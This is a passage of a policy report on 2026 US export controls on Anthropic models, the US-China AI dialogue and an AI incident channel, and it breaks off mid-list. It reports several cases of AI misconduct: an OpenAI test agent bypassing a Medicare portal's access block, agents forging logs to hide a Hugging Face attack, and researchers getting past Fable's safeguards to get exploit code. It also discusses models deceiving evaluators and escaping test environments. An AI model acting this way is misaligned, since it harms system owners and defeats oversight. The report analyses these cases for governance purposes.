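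The department's letter gave no specifics about the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists the reported reasons as a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, worries about unauthorised Chinese access, and fear of cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

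Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could repeat the test. More than 80 security specialists also argued in an open letter that Anthropic's models were only incrementally better than rival models.

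The White House saw it differently. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Barring foreigners was a poor remedy for a faulty safeguard, since American criminals could use the same trick. The order makes more sense as a response to the worry about China, or as a way to make Anthropic cooperate. The terms for lifting it suggest that the aim was cooperation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over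 99% of cases but refuses more harmless programming requests.

The order ended in stages. On 26 June the department let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, the stronger model, because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government. Washington therefore kept a say in who could use it after the legal restriction ended. In mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander described Mythos 5 as still limited to approved US users.

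It is also unclear whether the department had the power to issue such an order. Export controls cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that frontier models stay in the United States while customers abroad use them remotely, so it is hard to say what has been exported.

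Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the order with American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once anyone could get encryption software for free. Frontier models are easier to restrict because they run in the developer's data centres, but restricting them will become less effective if open models keep improving.

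### What Japan asked for

Japan had started asking for access a month before the order. On 12 May officials from its three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Japan. The banks wanted to use Mythos to strengthen their defences. The American side said it would consider their request favourably, and the Japanese government also asked for access on the banks' behalf, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*.

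Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 22 May that Bessent had promised the government and financial institutions access to Anthropic's Mythos within two weeks. The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI* adds that Japan's financial regulator urged firms the same day to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, if necessary by suspending their systems. Banks that may have to shut down their systems have a strong reason to want a tool that finds flaws before attackers do. CNA's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* reports that Katayama also set up a working group of officials and private firms.

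Mythos was a private company's product, and no export order restricted it in May. The Japanese government nevertheless negotiated with the US Treasury, which suggests that it already saw the US government as controlling access to the model.

In early July, after the order had ended, Nation Thailand reported that Katayama was still negotiating access for major financial institutions, despite Bessent's promise. *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that by August Japanese banks were working with Google and Anthropic on cyberdefence. This does not establish that the banks had Mythos 5, since both companies also sell other models.

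### The other allies at Évian

The order came three days before the G7 summit at Évian in France, where it became a main subject of the talks on AI.

The office of Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* also quotes Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who said the motive was defence because armed forces use the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity. Britain had a particular grievance because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the order barred foreign institutes along with everyone else.

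Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order undid this within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued at Évian that both sides would gain if Europeans could safely use the best models, because European and American financial systems were interconnected. Brussels also had an industrial motive, as it had proposed a law that month to keep access to important AI from depending on foreign governments.

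Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Emmanuel Macron appealed to American commercial interests, warning that nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment. Clubic reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, shared that fear and said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure.

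South Korea seems to have made no public request of its own. Some organisations there had access before the order, so it stood to lose the same access as Japan, but its government's motive has to be inferred.

The allies jointly proposed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use the strongest American models despite any restrictions. Diplomats presented it as a way to build defences against China, a concern Washington shared. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes diplomatic sources who called the conversations "delicate and evolving". The summit ended without a deal on the scheme.

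Two weeks later Washington lifted the order for everyone. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials had hinted this was more likely than special treatment for one ally. The allies' complaints may have helped, but the terms Lutnick set out concerned Anthropic's conduct.

The shutdown probably did little immediate damage because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, although The Next Web describes British hospitals and financial firms suddenly losing a tool they had built into their work. Allies had more reason to worry that a later order might withdraw a model hospitals had relied on for a year. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown with the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on one provider.

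European researchers disagreed about how to reduce that dependence. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin told the Science Media Center that Europe must build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos, and wanted to secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment, backed by credible trade threats. Röttger has the better case for the next few years. Britain's £500 million fund for home-grown AI is about what it costs to develop one or two leading models, and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that Europe also lacks large data centres and enough electricity. But a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order regardless of its contracts, so a government would need Washington to promise access.

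### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, while the order was still in force, an agent from another American company, OpenAI, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction and reached non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

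The Medicare web portal was not strictly critical infrastructure, since Australians could have managed without it for weeks. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government was much angrier about how long it took to learn of the hack.

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past tests. On 10 September they emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public reports of security problems. Staff there first saw the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had been checking the facts between discovering the breach and reporting it. Australia's systems had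 not detected the intrusion.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly. He had complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay and how the company gave notice. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that a taskforce would also consider whether anyone had committed a crime.

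In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans a law in 2027 that would require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation of their models and keep them secure during development. A new regulator could fine companies that did not comply. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that ministers are considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell anyone about incidents.

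Albanese appears to have made no public request to Washington for an apology or a promise of faster warning. Australia could press OpenAI directly, without involving Washington, because the company wants to do business there. Albanese may also have had diplomatic reasons. Washington had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes, and Australian organisations had been among those with access to Mythos. No minister has given either as a reason.

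The breach also strengthened Australia's interest in access. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, as saying that people who want to harm Australians have the latest technology and "we need to make sure we have the same, or better". The portal was an old system of the kind that nobody abroad has a reason to check. Government departments have until March 2027 to list systems with similar weaknesses.

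Washington's June order could not have prevented the breach, because it restricted who could use two released models. OpenAI was running its agent internally, without the usual safeguards of a public model.

### Proposals for agreed limits

Governments could also try to agree on targets that nobody may attack, such as hospitals or water supply. Xiao proposes that the United States and China identify protected categories of critical infrastructure, along with voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities. A negative list would name acts to avoid, such as releasing an agent that spreads from network to network without human control.

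Hacking by criminal gangs is already illegal in both countries, so the lists would add little unless they also covered the two governments' own hackers. Xiao focuses on non-state actors, which leaves those hackers out.

In 2015 United Nations experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. Under one, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report.

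The UN norm applies to far more countries than a US-China list would, but it is vaguer. Each state decides which of its own services are critical, so an attacker can say it did not know a target was protected. A shared list would remove that excuse. The table applies the norm and Xiao's two proposals to four peacetime cases.

| Case | UN norm | Protected categories | Negative list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
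| A state cuts off a city's electricity | Forbids it | Would forbid it if electricity is a category | Would forbid it if the list includes such attacks |
| A state hides in a water company's network but damages nothing | Does not clearly forbid it | Would forbid it only if the rule bars entry as well as damage | Could forbid it by name |
| A gang locks a hospital's records | Applies if a state knowingly supports the gang | Would need a duty to stop gangs | Would need a duty to stop gangs |
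| A company's agent breaks into a portal during a test | Does not apply, because no state intended damage | Would need a duty to supervise companies | Would need a duty to supervise companies |

In June 2021, Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of American infrastructure that he said should be off limits, an approach close to protected categories. Critics replied that such a list implies that everything else may be attacked. Drafters could add a sentence denying this, but an attacker can still infer from a short list where the response will be weakest.

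MacCarthy and Schonander think it is too early for Washington and Beijing to aim even at shared norms. They advise the two governments to compare methods of testing models and reducing risks until there is more trust. The risks they list include the danger that a model's faulty code or mistaken advice could damage critical infrastructure without any attacker. Engineers could discuss this danger without either government admitting what its hackers do.

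### Can anyone enforce such promises?

States have a poor record of keeping the promise they already made. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the experts' report, hackers cut power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In February 2024, the United States and several allies said that hackers backed by the Chinese state had gained lasting access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Russia and China deny the accusations.

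As with the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, inspectors cannot check compliance, because no government would open its intelligence agencies to them. AI makes checking even harder, because a small team can run many intrusions at once using a model that somebody else built. Australia did not notice a break-in by an AI agent that was not trying to harm it, and learned of it almost three months later because the company disclosed it, which a hostile state would not do.

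Defenders of the norm reply that a rule can be useful even when states break it. It gives the victim's allies an agreed standard to cite when they impose sanctions or expel diplomats, and governments accused of breaking it usually deny the attack rather than justify it. Some breaches are also hard to hide. A city losing power is obvious, and investigators have often worked out who was responsible, though this can take years.

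In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The evidence that the pledge worked is mixed. The security firm FireEye counted fewer successful break-ins by Chinese groups in the following months, but the decline had begun in 2014, and American officials later accused China of breaking the pledge.

The reply is persuasive for attacks that do visible damage, because victims can at least establish that someone broke the rule. It is much weaker for hidden access, which may go unnoticed for years and is not clearly forbidden by the UN norm. A ban on damage would be easier to enforce, but it would not cover the Chinese intrusions that Washington complained about in 2024. Covering them would require a ban on entry, which would also prohibit a kind of spying that neither government is likely to give up.

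## The US-China AI dialogue of 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, two years after their only earlier meeting, in Geneva. Both governments have confirmed one session, in New York on 20 September. By the end of that week, each had published a nearly identical three-sentence statement setting up a regular dialogue and promising a channel for AI incidents. Neither statement names a specific risk, so evidence of what each side wants comes mostly from anonymous officials, speeches and domestic rules.

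### The Beijing summit in May

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Aisafetychina reported that China's foreign ministry then announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to establish an AI dialogue between their governments. The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports and renewed access for American beef, and says that China will address shortages of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

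Washington had still agreed to the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. The fact sheet presents the trip as a success for American workers, farmers and industry, and a promise to talk about AI offered those groups no new sales. Beijing was selective too. Its statements did not affirm the goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, which the fact sheet describes as shared, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

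Bessent wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing was trying to extend the trade war truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue on any topic could help, since it gave Washington another reason to keep relations calm.

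Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to begin. The subject became more urgent in the meantime because of the July attack on Hugging Face. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part and forged logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators believed the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July.

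### Eight hours in New York

Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, on Sunday 20 September at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. The meeting lasted about eight hours and covered trade as well as AI, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Li Chenggang, his Chinese counterpart, also took part. Neither side has said how much of the meeting was about AI.

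Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of incidents such as security threats. He told reporters that the new mechanism was "going to be called the US-China AI dialogue" and that the two sides had agreed to meet again. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted the next day that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, which is standard language for Chinese accounts of trade talks.

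On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, alongside tariff cuts and new boards for trade and investment (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). He Lifeng and Bessent lead those consultations for their governments, and any follow-up on AI will also go through them.

### Why trade negotiators lead the talks

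According to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a senior US official told Axios that it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and Greer were already in charge of relations with China. The article also describes Bessent as a pragmatist whom companies and operators of critical infrastructure trust. A source told Reuters beforehand that the Chinese side might be led by Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors, but Beijing chose He, which grouped AI with trade.

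The main advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He have to meet anyway to discuss tariffs, rare earths and an expiring truce, so an AI session can follow without a separate trip. The Geneva channel, by contrast, never reached a second round. Both men also have enough authority to get a promise into a summit text, and they did so within a week.

Trade negotiators know little about testing frontier models. A Reuters source thought that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science minister, might attend. Gulf News mentions neither and names only trade officials besides Bessent and He. Asia Society criticised the Geneva channel for lacking technical expertise, and the new channel may have the same weakness unless specialists meet between sessions.

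Unrelated disputes can also disrupt the AI dialogue. If the truce lapsed in January and China stopped selling some metal that American factories need, Washington might cancel the next round of trade talks. That would also cancel the AI session, when each government was more inclined to suspect the other of an attack.

Negotiators who handle both AI safety and trade may also be tempted to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. Stanciuc reports that the New York talks left out chip export controls, the main restrictions behind China's complaints in Geneva. This keeps negotiators from using safety measures as leverage over those controls, but the AI dialogue is now part of trade talks that avoid the biggest trade dispute about AI.

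Having two senior trade officials negotiate probably does more good than harm for now. The two countries have so far promised to meet and to tell each other about incidents, and trade officials can negotiate such promises well. They would struggle to negotiate a common test for dangerous models.

### What Washington wanted to discuss

Reuters learned of the American agenda from people briefed on it in early September. Washington wanted the two countries to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Washington was worried about a future Chinese model with hacking skills like those of Anthropic's Mythos, and it planned to complain about distillation.

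Self-policing suits a US administration that opposes new rules for AI, and neither government has to admit inspectors. Laboratories are also usually the first to see what their own systems have done, but they don't always report it quickly. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach at least four weeks before telling Australia about it. Laboratories would have even less reason to hurry if the victim were a competitor in a rival country, and a Chinese company would probably ask Beijing before telling an American one anything.

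The worry about a Chinese Mythos is partly about open weights. Bessent told Axios he expected the talks to cover both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Once a criminal gang has copied an open model, the developer cannot switch it off. Chinese firms have already announced products they describe as Mythos-like. If one of them published the weights of a model that really was as capable as Mythos, defenders would lose whatever head start they still had.

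Washington could therefore ask Beijing to keep the strongest Chinese models closed. Such a rule would mainly affect Chinese developers, since American companies mostly sell their best models as closed services. Cai Cuihong, an expert on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned in May against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restrictions on open-source models, among other things. Cai also wants the two countries to work on cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control. But her objection to such restrictions could make an agreement about non-state actors difficult, even though Bessent and Chinese experts such as Xiao both name these actors as a shared danger.

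### What Beijing wanted to discuss

China's official announcement in May gave no details of the dialogue's scope, and no list like Reuters' has come out of Beijing. China's priorities have to be inferred from statements by officials, state media and academics, not all of whom speak for the government.

CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Xi's theme is human control of AI, which he raised in both Washington and Shenzhen, and that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that the technology could threaten humanity. Trump could easily accept a phrase as general as "human control of AI", since it doesn't specify what anyone has to stop doing.

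Beijing is much more specific about equal treatment. Shortly before the talks, a blog linked to state media criticised Anthropic and said that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. Cai adds that China would not accept assessments or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". The same rules can still affect the two countries differently. For example, an agreement to build nothing stronger than today's best model would preserve the American lead.

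That helps explain why Beijing resists a slowdown while warning about the same dangers as the people who propose one. In September, heads of American AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, argued that developers might need to pace their work if safeguards fell behind. Amodei made the argument in an essay that also called for blocking chip sales to China. Asked about the essay on 14 September, China's foreign ministry said that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in an interview with The Indian Express. Zhao notes that the ministry was responding to Amodei's framing and took no position on any particular method of slowing down.

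China's delegation in Geneva had wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI, and Chinese experts still made similar arguments in 2026. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested taking the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons into UN forums, and Cai wanted any arrangement to include developing countries. None of the eight results that Beijing published after the September summit mentions the UN, so Beijing was apparently willing to start a dialogue with Washington without settling the UN's role.

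The Chinese side was also concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Reuters. That concern is reasonable, because American companies' AI agents had broken into many outside systems over the summer.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer might send the stronger model a million programming problems, collect the answers, and train its own model to give similar ones. The second model acquires much of the skill at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

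In June, Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help create its K3 model. Reuters calls the practice "alleged" and reports no evidence from Kratsios and no reply from Moonshot. The timing is odd, because Fable 5 was public for only three days that month. Moonshot might have collected enough answers in that time by using many accounts at once, but it would then have had to train K3 on them almost immediately.

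Anthropic could check its records for suspicious numbers of questions, though it would find it harder to tie the accounts to Moonshot. Moonshot could rebut the charge by opening its training data to an outsider, but it has commercial reasons not to. Two governments that don't trust each other are unlikely to settle such a case in a trade meeting.

Whether distillation belongs in a dialogue about safety is debatable. There is a clear commercial motive for raising it, and Asia Times listed the protection of intellectual property beside frontier risks at the top of the expected agenda. The safety argument is that distillation can copy a model's skills without its safeguards. Anthropic's filters, for example, run on its own service, so another company that collects its models' answers does not get the filters.

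Even if the filters stop a distiller from collecting hacking instructions, a model trained on millions of harmless programming answers might still become better at hacking, because hacking skill can come with general coding skill, as it did in Mythos. The safety concern is therefore real, but a ban on distillation would also protect American companies' income, and Beijing is unlikely to overlook that.

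### What China tells its own developers

China's domestic guidance is better evidence of its officials' concerns than their statements to foreigners. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 comes from TC260, a technical committee on cybersecurity standards. According to Zhao, it lists three dangers that feature heavily in American debates: models that improve themselves, models that deceive their evaluators, and models that break out of test environments. Under the framework, developers should check safety during training.

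A model that deceives evaluators can make a safety test worthless. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice network, and the model recognises the test and fails on purpose. The developer concludes that the model is safe and releases it, and it then breaks into a real network for a customer. To catch this, testers might compare how the model behaves with and without signs that it is being tested. They could share such a method with a rival country without revealing much about how to build a stronger model, which makes testing one of the more promising subjects for the dialogue.

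The framework is guidance, however, so Chinese developers can ignore it without breaking the law. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect those companies' training data and algorithms, and some services need a security assessment before launch. Zhao says that simply publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. The rules also don't give outside evaluators the right to work inside a laboratory during training, a right that Amodei proposes for evaluators of American companies.

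The United States has no such requirement either. Trump's June executive order set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release, but the government had not published the criteria as of early September. Each side would therefore be asking the other for something it does not legally require at home.

Technical guidance from TC260 suggests that Chinese officials take the dangers of AI seriously, although not that they would accept a slower industry to avoid them. TC260 issued a practice guide on running AI agents securely in July and began consulting on another in September, and such guides have little use in diplomacy. China's cyberspace regulator also warned on 1 September about models getting around the controlled environments meant to contain them. That warning came three weeks before Xi left for Washington, so a sceptic could see it as Beijing preparing its position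 for the summit.

### The September texts, line by line

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Reuters' sources said Chinese officials regarded the AI talks as one of the summit's main results. This time both governments mentioned AI in their accounts. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and Beijing followed the next day with Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the Chinese text with the American wording in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

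| Point | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
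| Incidents | Agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | The two sides agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

The texts match about as closely as the two governments' sentences on nuclear weapons from Lima in 2024, and are equally good evidence of agreement. The difference between "by" and "in" November looks accidental. China's commerce ministry later wrote "before the end of November", according to Global Times.

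The agreed wording is also very general. The governments published no list of subjects, and neither text mentions cyberattacks, distillation, open models, human control or non-state actors. Washington and Beijing could each raise everything on their agendas under "risks", but the wording does not commit China to discussing Moonshot or the United States to discussing chips.

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) interprets the pact as an admission that each country is a serious competitor to the other. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts think the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

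### One dialogue with two names

The US changed its name for the dialogue within a week. On 20 September Bessent called it the "US-China AI dialogue". Two days later Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial intelligence" undersold the technology and that he hoped every country would say "super intelligence" instead, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法*. He thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House then renamed the dialogue and said that both leaders had agreed to the new term.

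Beijing did not use the American term for artificial intelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump wrote online that Xi had "seemed to like" the name, and that China has neither confirmed nor denied this. When a journalist asked about the difference in terms, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respects the American "choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the two sides could talk more as the technology develops.

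This was an easy way to avoid a quarrel, because China did not have to adopt the new name or contradict Trump in public. Washington had earlier been just as flexible about a Chinese phrase. Its May fact sheet referred to a "constructive relationship of strategic stability," which the Arms Control Association notes was Beijing's description of relations between the two countries. The fact sheet based that relationship on "fairness and reciprocity," and the September texts added "respect."

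Using both "AI" and "SI" (superintelligence) could cause disputes, because the White House uses "SI" for all AI, while researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people. If an ordinary coding agent shut down a Chinese port, Beijing would call that an AI incident, but an American official who wanted to avoid an awkward conversation could reply that no superintelligence was involved. That reply would contradict the White House's own use of the term, but a one-line definition in the agreed text would have ruled it out.

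### November: a speech, a chip rule and a summit

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The September text had not included pre-release testing, which overlaps with the measures for developers in China's framework. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

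On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule closes a way around older controls, since a Chinese company that can't buy such chips might otherwise rent time on them in another country. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times reports, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times reports that the US Treasury was among the agencies that helped draft the latest curbs. Its head, Bessent, was due to discuss shared risks with He Lifeng.

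The presidents met anyway, in Shenzhen on 19 November, with He and Bessent present. Each president kept his own term even in the Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). Xi uses the ordinary term for AI when he calls for human control, while Trump asks for cooperation in agriculture, energy and "超级智能" (superintelligence). The two sides also agreed to write an action plan for their relationship, though it is unclear from the readout whether the plan will cover AI.

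Trump told the broadcaster NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal limits on superintelligence. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. At the Asia-Pacific summit that week, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, and he repeated his opposition to global regulation. These positions are compatible if the limits he has in mind are national or very small, but they give Chinese negotiators little idea of what he would sign.

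### The session planned for 27 November

The next session of the dialogue was supposed to take place on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. It describes rounds of online and in-person preparation over the agenda and participants. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as upcoming. It is unclear whether they took place. There appears to be no public account of a meeting on 27 November, and no announcement of a postponement or cancellation.

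If Bessent and He did not meet again, the governments may have missed the only deadline in their agreed text. They could also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The Korea Times had read the American wording as referring to that summit, and both lead negotiators were there. The governments may also have held a session quietly, but they would have had little reason to hide a routine meeting that both had announced two months earlier.

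The table shows how firmly each element of the dialogue stood in early December.

| Element | Who has stated it | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, in matching texts | Agreed; one confirmed session |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in matching texts | Agreed in principle; no published procedures |
| A second exchange in November | Both governments | Agreed; not established whether it took place |
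| Use of the term "super intelligence" | White House | Announced by one side; China respects the American usage |
| Minimal limits on AI | Trump | Announced by one side, without definitions |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent | Announced by one side |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent | An American expectation |
| Self-policing by laboratories | Anonymous source on the American agenda | A proposal |
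| An action plan for the wider relationship | Chinese readout | Still to be written; AI's place in it is unknown |

When the presidents meet in Miami in mid-December, chips will probably matter more to Beijing than anything on the AI dialogue's agenda, because another round of chip controls could cost Chinese companies far more than a weak safety agreement would. The trade truce expires on 10 January, so Bessent and He have a reason to keep meeting whether or not they discuss AI.

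## The US-China channel for AI incidents

The channel for AI incidents is the most concrete result of the talks between Washington and Beijing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said it could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. So far it exists only as one sentence in each government's summit text and some remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

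### What the two governments have made public

Neither government has said who will staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in mid-November. They have not published a format for the alerts either. The channel came out of trade talks, but trade officials need not staff it, and few of them could understand an urgent technical warning.

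Descriptions of what would trigger an alert vary. In September Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). By November he was referring to "serious incidents". The Taiwanese outlet UDN describes a channel for major emergencies, while the agreed texts refer only to "incidents".

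Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that alerts could cover both acts by a country's own AI system that the other country might mistake for an attack and rogue AIs that either side detects anywhere in the world. Lawfare gives an example of the second kind, in which China learns that a laboratory in a third country has lost control of a system that is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Governments will probably be much more willing to report incidents involving other people's systems than those involving their own.

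It is also unclear how the channel fits with existing lines of communication. The two countries have had a hotline between leaders since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. CBS News reported that they also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. If a Chinese company's AI agent got into an American naval contractor's systems, officials would first have to decide which line to use.

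On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is operating.

### Six steps from an incident to a response

A useful warning depends on six steps, and each can fail.

1. Someone detects the incident. AI agents work quickly and can hide their traces, and a laboratory that runs many tests at once may not read its own records for days.
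2. Someone attributes it to a particular system. The victim sees an intruder but not where it came from, while the developer may see only a test that went strangely.
3. The developer decides to tell its government, and the government decides to tell its rival. Lawyers, investors and intelligence agencies may all prefer to wait.
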